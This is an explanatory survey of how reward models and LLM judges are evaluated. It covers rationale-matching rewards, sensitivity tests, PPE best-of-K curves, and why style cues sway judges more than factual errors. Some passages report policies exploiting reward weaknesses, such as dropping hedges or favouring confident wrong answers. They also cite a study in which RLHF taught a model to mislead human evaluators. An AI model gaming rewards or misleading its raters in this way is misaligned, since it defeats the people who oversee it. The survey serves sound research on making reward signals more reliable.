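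Suppose people gave four reasons, and the judge's first, third and fourth reasons match. The shares of matching reasons up to those positions are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4, so average precision is 2.42 / 4, or about 0.60. If the third, fourth and fifth reasons match instead, it falls to 0.36. A right verdict with no matching reasons gets a reward of 0, but it would still get 1 under the bonus scheme. Rewarding the reasons alone also failed, because the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

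| Judge | Reward in training | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict and reasons | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict only | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict and reasons | 87.1 | 82.0 |

The JudgeBench gains are 32 and 22 pairs out of 350. Correct answers in JudgeBench don't depend on anyone's preferences, so the judges improved at more than imitating annotators. But the experiment doesn't show exactly why, because the new reward also carries more information than a simple right or wrong, and any graded signal might have helped somewhat.

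Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. Rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, while the combined reward raised it to 0.37. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% under the verdict-only reward, but such reasons almost disappeared under the combined reward. Most of the improvement didn't carry over to a separate set of creative writing, where the combined reward raised consistency only from 0.24 to 0.25.

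Binghai Wang and colleagues then used the 30-billion-parameter judges to train a policy model. On Arena Hard v2, a set of demanding user requests, the combined reward raised the creative writing score from 62.0% to 69.1%. The score on other hard prompts rose from 19.1% to 21.2%, which is within the margin of error. The clearest gain was therefore on tasks where factual accuracy usually matters least, although the team suggests that careful checking of requirements such as word limits explains the gain.

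### Are human reasons the right standard?

Both studies treat human reasons as the standard, but people also choose answers for their style. One human-written list of reasons in HelpSteer3 includes a correct objection that an answer invented the plot of a television episode, along with a complaint that the answer is too wordy. A judge must mention both to get full marks.

People also miss errors, and the processing of their remarks can discard errors they found. In another comparison, a user claims that Margaret Thatcher hypnotized "Geoffrey Hurd". One annotator pointed out that the minister's name was Douglas Hurd, but GPT-5 removed this remark from the list as extraneous. When GPT-5 later judged the pair, it mentioned Douglas Hurd, which matched none of the remaining human reasons. It still scored 100% because the measure doesn't penalize extra reasons, but the training reward does. If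 a judge lists an error that people missed and then all three human reasons, average precision is 0.64 instead of 1, so training could discourage a judge from listing its best finding first.

Another model also decides whether two reasons match. Binghai Wang and colleagues replaced this model with a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1, and the scores hardly changed (R² = 0.983, where 1 means one set predicts the other perfectly). The two models agree, but both could misread reasons in the same way. In the other study, GPT-5 mini did the matching during training and agreed with 86% of the 49 human labels, so about one in seven of its labels may have been wrong.

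### Written reasons and real causes

Even a rationale that matches the human one may not describe how the judge reached its verdict. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) distinguishes explanations that are plausible to readers from those that are faithful to the actual decision process. Comparing a judge's reasons with human ones mostly tests plausibility.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) added false dates to pairs of answers to factual questions. They labelled one answer as from 1950 and the other as from 2025, then swapped the labels. GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when that answer had the newer date, but its explanations never mentioned the date. Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in 57% of its explanations, but its choices still shifted by 32 points.

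Judges may be less swayed by labels if they write down the evidence first. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked five small open models to judge pairs of summaries, mostly paraphrases of each other, with false labels for which one came from a language model. When the researchers revealed the true labels, the judges changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases. This fell to between 5% and 22% when the judges had to note down quoted evidence and score each summary from those notes alone before deciding. But this procedure also produced many more ties when the judges saw no labels. Ties are reasonable for paraphrases, but some of the stability may come from the judges calling more ties.

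### Changing one property at a time

A more direct test is to change the answer and disregard the judge's explanation. A good judge should change its verdict when the relevant property changes, but not when only something irrelevant does. Jianlin Chen and colleagues applied this test to overclaiming in scientific sentences, which means claiming more than the evidence supports. For example, "the method may improve performance in this basin" becomes an overclaim if "this basin" changes to "all basins", or if "may improve" changes to "substantially and consistently improves".

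Language models wrote and screened the edits, but three people decided whether each one made the sentence claim too much. After this check, 246 edits that should change the verdict remained, along with 96 that should not, such as a change of format or word order. The study reports two numbers:

- **Invariance:** the share of irrelevant edits after which the verdict stays the same.
- **Sensitivity:** the share of relevant edits after which the verdict changes.

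A judge that always gives the same verdict has perfect invariance and zero sensitivity, so neither number is enough alone. Seven judges graded the sentences, and the team set a cutoff for each judge that kept its invariance at 0.90 or higher. Average invariance was 0.945, but average sensitivity was only 0.319. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest sensitivity, 0.561.

All seven judges were more sensitive to changes that made a claim cover more cases than to changes that made it sound more certain, with average sensitivities of 0.383 and 0.262. Removing a hedge such as "may" changed the verdict only 21% of the time. This is a serious weakness in a judge used for training, because a policy model could drop its hedges, usually without changing the verdict.

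The sensitivity figures probably understate the judges' sensitivity somewhat, because a judge can notice a change without moving its grade enough to alter the verdict. Most of the judges were also small or inexpensive models. None of the edits introduced a false fact, so 0.319 doesn't measure how often judges detect factual errors. But the method could be used to test that too, and it works on scalar reward models, which give no written reasons to inspect. In RM-Bench's Schrödinger's cat example, a small test of this kind, an extra clause moved the score far more than the error did.

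## Preference Proxy Evaluations: does accuracy predict the trained model?

Developers mostly test reward models to decide which one to use, so a test is useful to them only if higher-scoring reward models lead to better answers. Frick, Li and colleagues introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) and checked its scores against language models they had trained. One part of PPE contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots, and the other part tests correctness.

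### Thirty-two answers to each question

The correctness questions come from five benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (college-level knowledge), MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), MBPP-Plus (short Python programs) and IFEval (instructions that a program can check). Four small or inexpensive models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini) each answered up to 500 questions per benchmark 32 times. The benchmark's own checker marked every answer. For MATH, the team added a symbolic solver, which accepts 7/4 when the answer key has 1¾. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, so a fifth of the average score has little to do with factual or logical correctness.

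Frick and colleagues generally dropped a question if fewer than 10% or more than 90% of a model's answers were right. As in JudgeBench, this keeps questions where the choice of answer matters. It also removes many questions that a model got right only by guessing. The final set has 2,555 prompts and 81,760 answers, and all the mistakes are ones the models made themselves when answering.

The 10% cutoff works less well on GPQA, where each question has four options and random guessing is right 25% of the time. Some of the correct answers probably come from bad reasoning, and a reward model could reasonably score them low.

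### When more choice makes the answer worse

A best-of-K curve shows how often the reward model's favourite among K answers is right, for K from 1 to 32:

score(K) = average of g(highest-scoring of K answers)

Here g is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The end score is the value at K = 32, and the maximum score is the highest value on the curve.

Suppose half of a model's answers to a question are right and get a reward of 2. Another 45% are wrong and get a reward of 1. The last 5% are wrong but long and confident, and get a reward of 3. When the reward model picks from a sample of K answers, it picks a right one only if the sample contains at least one right answer and none of the confident wrong ones. The probability of this is 0.95^K − 0.45^K.

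| K | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least one answer is right | 50% | 75% | 94% | 99.6% | ~100% | ~100% |
| The chosen answer is right | 50% | 70% | 77% | 66% | 44% | 19% |

The maximum score is 77% and the end score is 19%. Yet the pairwise accuracy is 90%, meaning a right answer outscores nine out of ten wrong ones. The remaining wrong answers are at the top of the ranking, and a larger sample is more likely to include them.

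PPE also reports the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures how well the reward model's scores separate right answers from wrong ones. If a developer accepts every answer that scores above a cutoff, lowering the cutoff lets in more right answers and more wrong ones. The ROC curve plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted. The area under it equals the probability that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the example the AUC is 0.90, and the problem doesn't show up in it, just as it doesn't in pairwise accuracy. Raw scores aren't comparable between questions, so Frick and colleagues rescale each question's 32 scores to run from 0 to 1 before computing the AUC.

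Real curves also fall from their maximum. On Llama 3 8B's answers, a simple rule that prefers longer answers had an average maximum score of 44.8% over the five benchmarks and an average end score of 31.7%. Athene-RM-70B, the best reward model in the comparison, went from 66.9% to 65.3%, a gap small enough to be noise, since chance tends to inflate the highest point on a curve. The size of the fall also depends on which model wrote the answers. The reward model InternLM2-7B lost 4 points on Gemma's answers and 10 on Claude's.

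In 2026, Wang and colleagues plotted the same kind of curves for their diffusion reward models. Average accuracy rose from 51.2% with two answers to 57.4% with 16, but only to 57.6% with 32. Some older reward models in their comparison levelled off earlier or declined.

### Accuracy in 2024

LLM judges can't easily rank 32 answers at once, so Frick and colleagues also drew five pairs per question, each with one right and one wrong answer.

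| Judge or reward model | MMLU-Pro | MATH | GPQA | MBPP-Plus | IFEval | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Athene-RM-70B | 77 | 79 | 59 | 68 | 62 | 69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (judge) | 81 | 86 | 63 | 54 | 58 | 68 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 62 | 68 | 55 | 74 | 62 | 64 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 70 | 57 | 52 | 61 | 61 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 70 | 65 | 57 | 49 | 63 | 61 |
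| Rule that prefers longer answers | 48 | 50 | 48 | 31 | 52 | 46 |

These percentages are now out of date. The best mean was 69%, and no model in the comparison exceeded 63% on GPQA. By September 2026, Wang and colleagues had listed Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B at 75.1%. Claude's accuracy on MATH was 86% with one standard judging prompt and 63% with another.

The length rule scored 31% on MBPP-Plus, so the right program was usually the shorter one. Preferring the shorter program would have scored about 69%, ties aside, more than every judge and reward model except OffsetBias. The coding part therefore contains style cues, even though the same model wrote both answers. Some of OffsetBias's 74% may come from this, because its developers trained it on data meant to remove biases toward cues like length.

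### Nine reward models put to a vote

To find out what the benchmark scores predict, Frick and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separately with each of nine reward models. Each reward model scored 16 of Llama's answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The top-scoring answer became the chosen one, and an answer of random rank became the rejected one. The team trained Llama on these pairs with DPO and put the nine resulting models on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024. Visitors, who didn't know which models they were comparing until after they voted, cast 12,190 votes.

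| Reward model | Mean correctness accuracy | Rating of the trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Athene-RM-70B | 69 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 60 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias | 64 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM | 61 | 1189 |
| None (Llama before this training) | | 1178 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 61 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 56 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 63 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 61 | 1172 |

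The ratings have margins of about ±10 points. The best of the nine trained models is rated 44 points above the worst, which on the usual scale for such ratings means it would win about 56% of votes between the two. Training with four of the nine reward models did not improve Llama.

The two columns have a linear correlation of about 0.60, below the roughly 0.67 needed for significance at the 5% level with nine data points. Without Athene-RM-70B, the correlation drops to about 0.33. Several of PPE's creators had also built the Athene models, though the votes were blind. Of the two InternLM2 models, the larger was more accurate, but the model trained with it was rated 31 points lower.

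Pairwise accuracy and AUC predicted the trained models' ratings best among the correctness measures, and MATH was the most predictive benchmark. Maximum and end scores were weaker predictors, which is a little surprising, since every chosen answer in the training data was a best-of-16 pick. Accuracy on human votes predicted the ratings better than any correctness measure did. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their test overall, and up to 0.80 when they judged each reward model by its weaker categories of prompts. They suggest that a policy model can exploit any subject where the reward model is weak. Reward models with higher scores on the original RewardBench, by contrast, tended to produce models with lower ratings.

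The main comparison contains more than 70 correlations calculated from the same nine models, so the highest ones probably owe something to luck.

A larger problem is that the votes measure preference, not correctness. A model that became more accurate but duller could have lost votes, so the experiment can't show whether a reward model with a higher correctness score trains a more accurate model. Accuracy on human votes also had an advantage over the other measures, because its test pairs, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena. When the team adjusted the ratings for length and Markdown, accuracy on human votes became slightly less predictive, while the correctness measures stayed about as predictive as before.

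### Selection is easier to predict than training

Liu and colleagues compared reward models' scores on RM-Bench, which includes three styles of each answer, with policy models' results in mathematics, code and safety. They used four reward models, each trained on 60,000 examples from a different preference dataset. Each reward model had been used to train a policy model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. The correlation between RM-Bench scores and policy results was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 (p = 0.51) for the original RewardBench. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if there were no relation.

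These p-values are consistent with twelve data points, presumably four policy models tested on three subjects. Twelve results from four models aren't independent, so the evidence is weaker than p = 0.07 suggests. With so little data, correlations of 0.55 and 0.21 are hard to tell apart. The team also used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for code, reasoning that code answers tend to share a style. That is reasonable, but the choice could have favoured RM-Bench.

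The evidence on best-of-N selection is much stronger. For RewardBench 2, where most items have one right answer among four, Malik and colleagues used Tulu 3 8B SFT to write 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average results of the answers they selected. Scores on the mathematics part predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well. The reward models ranged from weak to strong, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than it would be among the ten best.

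*PRMB* (2026) tests reward models on counselling dialogues. RewardBench 2 scores had a rank correlation of 0.633 (p ≈ 0.067) with its best-of-N results, compared with 0.700 for PRMB's own scores. The best-of-N results measured how closely the selected replies resembled a counsellor's, not their correctness.

Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from the same Tulu model, which averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. Well-matched reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised that average to about the same level, close to the 60.3 of a Tulu model trained with DPO. A very low RewardBench 2 score predicted a bad result, but above about 50, higher scores barely improved the trained model. The team reported the best checkpoint from several settings for each reward model, so the results may not show differences in how easily training goes wrong.

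Some reward models with high scores barely improved the policy. They came from Llama 3.1 Instruct, whereas the policy came from Tulu 3. Both families share the Llama 3.1 base model and differ only in later training, yet this mismatch had the strongest effect in the experiment. Results also dropped when the reward model had trained on different prompts from those in the PPO run. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's recipe to their own model instead of downloading that reward model.

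It isn't clear how general the lineage effect is. In the Chatbot Arena experiment, Skywork's reward model came from Llama 3.1 8B, like the policy, and didn't help, while InternLM2-7B, from an unrelated family, raised the rating by 26 points. DPO on a fixed set of pairs may be less sensitive to lineage than PPO.

Wang and colleagues' training runs are a smaller example of the same unpredictability. They trained the Tulu model with three reward models. ArmoRM had the highest RewardBench 2 score of the three, 66.5%, but the policy trained with it had the lowest score on the chatbot test MT-Bench, 71.5. The other two reward models scored 65.6% and 62.9% on RewardBench 2, and the policies trained with them scored 74.8 and 73.6 on MT-Bench, respectively.

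### Letting a reward model play the truth

Votes and benchmarks are imperfect measures of how good a policy really is. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, avoided the problem by treating one reward model as the truth. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. Every model took a turn as the truth while the other nine acted as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 combinations. The team then optimized one policy for the truth and another for the substitute, and calculated

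share of the gain = (J(substitute's policy) − J(start)) / (J(truth's policy) − J(start))

where J is the average score that the "true" reward model gives to a policy's answers. If the starting policy scores 1, the policy optimized for the truth scores 3 and the other scores 2, the substitute achieved half of the possible gain.

Accuracy correlated with this share at 0.75 under best-of-N selection and 0.64 under PPO. Substitutes with similar accuracy could still achieve quite different shares. These reward models differed only in label noise, so accuracy may well be less predictive when models also differ in base model and training data.

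Taking the test answers from the policy model itself did not consistently improve the predictions. The choice of which answers to compare mattered more. The most informative pairs were a middling and a poor answer for best-of-N, and a top and a middling answer for PPO, probably because PPO pushes the policy further toward the top of the ranking. Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation only slightly, from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-N and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO.

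Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy should imply in the simplest case. Suppose that the measured score is the true score plus independent noise, and that both follow a normal distribution. If an answer's measured score is some distance above average, its true score is on average only a fraction d of that distance above average:

d = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of noise)

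In this case, their equations reduce to

d = sin²(π · (accuracy − ½))

At 75% accuracy, d is 0.5, so half of an answer's measured lead is real. At 90% accuracy, d is about 0.90, and at 60% it is about 0.10.

In this simple case, stronger selection raises true quality less than it raises the scores, but it never makes the answers worse on average. Experiments that used the unflipped reward model as the truth followed this pattern, with true scores hardly falling as selection got stronger. When the model trained on 15% flipped labels was the truth, true scores fell noticeably for nearly every substitute, even where accuracy was similar. That fall means the errors can't have been independent noise. Strong selection apparently found answers that the substitute overrated, like the confident wrong answers in the best-of-K example.

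### Accurate scores that teach slowly

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues proved that if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to a policy's answers, both the measured and the true reward rise slowly in training.

Suppose a policy model answers correctly half the time. One reward model gives every right answer 0.51 and every wrong answer 0.50, so its pairwise accuracy is 100%. A second gives right answers 1 and wrong answers 0, except for one answer in ten, which gets the opposite score. On average, the second model scores right answers 0.8 higher than wrong ones, compared with 0.01 for the first, so the policy learns faster from it.

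Multiplying all the scores by a constant would fix this example, but it wouldn't help a developer compare two policies when the same reward model gives one policy's answers widely spread scores and the other's nearly equal scores. Razin and colleagues therefore conclude that different starting policies can need different reward models. This might explain part of the lineage effect in the PPO runs.

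The Chatbot Arena experiment could not have detected a problem with the spread of reward scores. Its reward models only ranked the 16 answers to each prompt, and DPO did not use the size of the scores.

### Errors that do no harm

Not every wrong score matters equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied which answers gain probability during policy gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO. In the simplest version of their model, with one prompt and unrelated answers, the push on an answer y is

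push = π(y) · (r(y) − average score)

where π(y) is the probability that the policy writes y. An answer that scores below average loses probability, and one that the policy almost never writes has little influence whatever its score. Errors on such answers are usually harmless. The exception is the best answer, which needs a high score to gain probability.

A reward model's error can even help training. Suppose the perfect answer is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the policy writes them with probabilities of 1%, 30% and 69%. The average reward is −0.44. The push toward an answer is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. That is 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the perfect one, so the policy moves toward the mediocre answer first. Shang and colleagues proved that it can stay near such an answer for an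 arbitrarily long time. If the reward model mistakenly gives the mediocre answer −1, the average falls to −0.98 and only the perfect answer gets a positive push.

By the same reasoning, a reward model can slow training by giving a middling score to a bad answer that the policy often writes. This error is less obvious than scoring a bad answer above the best one.

FormalRewardBench proposes partial credit for failed proofs. Shang and colleagues tested partial credit by training a small Qwen model to satisfy two constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half the reward for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only full success could teach it both. In some other cases, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed. For proofs, partial credit may be risky when a few attempts already succeed, because the model could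 get stuck producing half-finished proofs.

The team then turned the theory into a measure called harm-aware accuracy. It forgives a wrong ranking if every rejected answer scores below the average for the policy's own answers:

highest score of a rejected answer < max(score of the chosen answer, policy's average score)

To test the new measure, Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and used ArmoRM's scores as the truth. It usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but all the correlations were below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving more weight to answers that the policy was likely to write didn't consistently help.

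*R-Align* (2026) reports a much stronger relation for judges that write reasons. Verdict accuracy predicted RLHF results only weakly, but a score based on both verdicts and reasons had a correlation of 0.947 with those results on HelpSteer3. HelpSteer3 records human preferences, so the relation may not hold for correctness labels. The score also cannot rank scalar reward models, because they give no reasons.

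## Why errors are harder to detect than style

In RM-Bench's example about Schrödinger's cat, an extra clause affected the score far more than a factual error did. Results like this have several possible explanations. The judge may be unable to solve the problem, or the people who labelled its training data may have been unable to check the answers. Style may be easier to learn than correctness. The judge may also be checking whether a text is coherent instead of whether it is true. These explanations are compatible, but they make different predictions.

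### Is the claim true?

Comparing accuracy on human preferences with accuracy on right and wrong answers doesn't settle whether errors are harder to detect than style. In their work on diffusion reward models, Wang and colleagues list 21 reward models and judges with scores on both parts of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), human votes and correctness. Eleven of the 21 scored higher on correctness. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, for example, picked the right answer in 75.1% of the correctness pairs and agreed with 70.6% of the human votes. InternLM2-7B scored slightly lower on correctness, at 60.4% compared with 62.1% on votes.

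The two percentages also have different ceilings, because votes are noisy. Suppose that each vote departs from the typical preference with probability e. Two raters then agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². The 63% agreement between raters on Anthropic's preference collection corresponds to an e of about 0.25. If a reward model matches the typical preference with probability a, it matches a single vote with probability

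a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 25% of the vote labels are wrong (e = 0.25), a measured accuracy of 62.1% implies a true accuracy of about 74% (a = 0.74). InternLM2-7B's 60.4% needs little correction because those labels come from answer keys and programs, so the gap grows from 2 points to about 14. But the 25% noise level comes from a different collection. Votes also reflect both substance and style, so even a large gap wouldn't show that style is easier to detect.

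Changing an answer's style without changing its content gives better evidence. RM-Bench varies length and layout, and hard accuracy is usually far below easy accuracy, but the rewriting sometimes changed the content too. Fein and colleagues changed only one phrase in answers to questions from four knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, writing some as "The answer is ..." and others as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ..." When only the correct answer had the hedge, the accuracy of five reward models fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to a wrong answer with a hedge, although the hedged one is less misleading.

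A reward model can reasonably score a hedged right answer slightly below a direct one, but hedging should affect the score less than correctness does. Errors are harder to detect than style for many reward models in the sense that a change of style can move the score more than an error does. This isn't true of every judge. GPT-6 Astra picks the right answer in 93% of JudgeBench's pairs, where the same model wrote both answers and length doesn't indicate which is right.

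### Solving and judging

If judges miss errors because they can't solve the problems, the models that solve the most problems should also be the best judges. Tan and colleagues tested this by having four models answer JudgeBench's 350 questions directly.

| Model | All, solving | All, judging | Mathematics, solving | Mathematics, judging | Coding, solving | Coding, judging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
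| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6 | 64.3 | 60.7 | 66.1 | 88.1 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7 | 56.9 | 67.9 | 69.6 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 56.6 | 58.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3 | 47.1 | 37.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 |

(The published table appears to swap Llama's solving scores for mathematics and reasoning. It gives 63.3% for mathematics, which no whole number of the 56 questions can produce.)

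The four models rank in the same order as solvers and as judges, but a model's best subject for solving isn't its best for judging. Three of the four solved coding problems more often than mathematics problems, yet all four judged mathematics better. Tan and colleagues conclude that programs are harder to evaluate and logical errors in mathematics are easier to identify. One likely reason is that a judge that has worked out a number can compare it with each solution's final answer. Two correct programs may look nothing alike, so a judge can't identify the failing candidate just by writing its own program.

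GPT-4o's overall scores of 54.6% and 56.6% don't show that it is equally good at both tasks. They are close partly because JudgeBench contains only questions that GPT-4o answers inconsistently, so its solving score could hardly have been near 0 or 100%. The tasks are also scored differently. A solver has to produce the right answer, whereas a judge picks between two answers and must pick correctly in both orders. Random verdicts would score about the same as Gemini's 26.2% on coding.

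Judges do better when given reference answers, so knowing the answer clearly helps. But a judge may still be able to recognise answers it couldn't have produced.

Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 grade their own solutions to Hard2Verify problems. For each problem, they compared the share of steps the model got right with the share it labelled correctly. The share labelled correctly was higher on all but a few problems, and they take this as a sign that verifying is easier than solving.

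Comparing a judge's accuracy with the solver's is a weak test, because a judge that calls every step right will label exactly as many steps correctly as the solver got right. GPT-4.1 would pass this test even though it missed six out of seven wrong steps, since its verdicts match about 63% of all the labels and only 58% of the steps are right.

In the same experiment, Gemini had the most trouble finding its own errors, but GPT-5 missed more errors in Gemini's solutions than in its own, and all three judges found Claude's errors the easiest to catch. If judges missed errors because they would have made the same ones, each should have had the most trouble with its own. Detection seems to depend on how obvious the solver's mistakes are as well as on what the judge can solve.

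### Recognising facts before producing them

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) provide firmer evidence that models can recognize a fact before they can produce it. They invented 150 facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight open models on paraphrases of them. During training, they checked whether each model could name the cure when asked, and whether it could accept the true cure and reject a false one.

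The models consistently learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them. At some points, recognition was well above chance while production was near zero. After further training on unrelated facts, production collapsed, but recognition declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

Real facts show a similar gap. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 produced the correct final score half the time. It accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. If its verdicts on a correct score and a false one are independent, it would accept only the correct score in 0.80 × 0.88 = 70% of pairs, only the false one in 0.20 × 0.12 = 2%, and both or neither in the remaining 27%. Guessing in that 27% would bring its accuracy on pairs to 84%, even though it can recall only half of the scores.

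Recognizing a right answer can also be easier than producing one merely because right answers may look different from wrong ones. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right option on MMLU-Pro without seeing the question, and it succeeded 41% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Invented names and altered basketball scores probably leave fewer such clues, but any comparison between solving and choosing has this weakness.

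Davidson and colleagues also found that when they replaced a fact in the training data with a new version, the models produced the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one as correct. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 made a milder version of this mistake with weekly music charts. They were less likely to reject a false claim about a song's position if the song held that position in a neighbouring week. A judge may therefore accept an answer that used to be true or is nearly true, even on a subject it knows.

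More reasoning effort didn't meaningfully improve recognition overall. The models often could neither produce nor recognise winning lottery numbers, which few texts mention. Lack of knowledge is a good explanation for missed errors of this kind, but a weaker one for missed errors in familiar material, where models can often recognise facts they can't recall.

### Labels from people who couldn't check

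The labels may also be at fault. A rater who can't tell whether an answer is true has to choose on other grounds, and a reward model trained on those choices learns to do the same. For example, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found that crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive text.

Training on human approval can make errors even harder to detect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming tasks. RLHF made the model's answers more convincing but no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming tasks. More time would probably have helped the evaluators, but labellers who produce training data also work under time pressure.

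Repeated ratings of the same answer show how uncertain such labels are. Wang and colleagues analysed a version of HelpSteer2, a collection in which several people rated each answer from 0 to 4. Helpfulness ratings differed by at least two points on 43.5% of the answers, and correctness ratings did so on 42.0%. If the raters could reliably check the answers, they should have agreed much more about correctness than about helpfulness, which is partly a matter of taste. About a quarter of the answers received both low and high correctness ratings.

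Some of this disagreement may be about how serious an error is, not whether there is one. People can agree when a criterion is easy to apply. In another collection, MultiPref, raters were unanimous about harmlessness in 87% of cases, though perhaps only because few of the answers were harmful.

If poor labels are the cause, better-informed raters should produce reward models that detect errors better. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that roughly tests this. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs of answers from each of three public forums, treating the answer with more net upvotes as the preferred one. They also trained it on StackExchange's mathematics board alone.

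| Source of the pairs | PPE, human votes | PPE, correctness | RM-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 60.9 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 60.7 |
| StackExchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 72.5 |
| StackExchange, mathematics board | 62.9 | 62.0 | 75.0 |

StackExchange specialises in professional and technical questions, and its voters are presumably better at checking the answers. This could explain the StackExchange model's advantage of almost 12 points on RM-Bench. But the model was also the best at predicting ordinary human votes, and the forums differ in subject and writing style, so voter expertise may not be the only cause.

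### Style as a shortcut

Even if every label were right, a reward model could learn to rely on something that predicts the labels in its training data but isn't what the task is about. This is called *shortcut learning*. *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting and markers of confidence among the common shortcuts in reward models. *RRM* (2024) notes that if 80% of the chosen answers are longer, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens.

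The training formula helps explain why such a shortcut can crowd out correctness. If the chosen answer leads by m, the pair pushes the two scores apart with a strength of

1 − σ(m)

Suppose a reward model has learned only to prefer the longer answer, which is the chosen one in 80% of the training pairs. The loss is lowest when the model scores the longer answer higher by ln 4, or about 1.39, because σ(1.39) ≈ 0.8. For a pair that fits this rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference then has a magnitude of only 0.2. If the chosen answer is also the correct one, the model will learn little about correctness from the pair, because length already predicts the label.

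The exceptions push with a strength of 0.8, four times as hard. The model can learn about correctness from them, but only if it can detect correctness and the labels follow it. If many of the exceptions are labelling mistakes, the model has less to learn from them, so bad labels and shortcuts reinforce each other.

*A Long Way to Go* (2023) tracked individual training pairs over several passes through the data and recorded how far the chosen answer's score exceeded the rejected answer's after each pass. For most pairs, the difference stayed near zero, so the reward models had barely learned them. In most of the pairs they learned easily, the chosen answer was the longer one. When a reward model was confidently wrong, it had nearly always preferred the longer answer. Balancing the data for length did not fully solve the problem.

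Features other than length can also reveal which model wrote an answer. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examined training pairs whose two answers came from different models. It counted features such as bold type and hash marks, excluding length, in answers to grade-school mathematics problems, then reduced the counts to two numbers per answer. Using those numbers, a simple linear classifier could easily tell the two models apart. If one model wrote all the chosen answers, recognising the writer would be enough to predict the labels. The paper didn't test the effect of removing these features during training, so it shows that the shortcut was available but not that it caused the poor results.

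Fein and colleagues tested whether finished reward models respond to which language model wrote an answer. They measured how typical each answer was of a particular language model, compared with nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The average strength of the correlation was only about 0.1, though it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Recognising the writer therefore does affect the reward, but usually only slightly.

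If style is easier to learn than error detection, reward models should rely on style less as training continues. Wang, Lin and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million StackExchange pairs, using each pair only once. At every size, loss on tests with deliberately flawed answers, including answers with inserted factual errors, kept falling as the training data grew. The models also became more neutral toward style as they scaled up.

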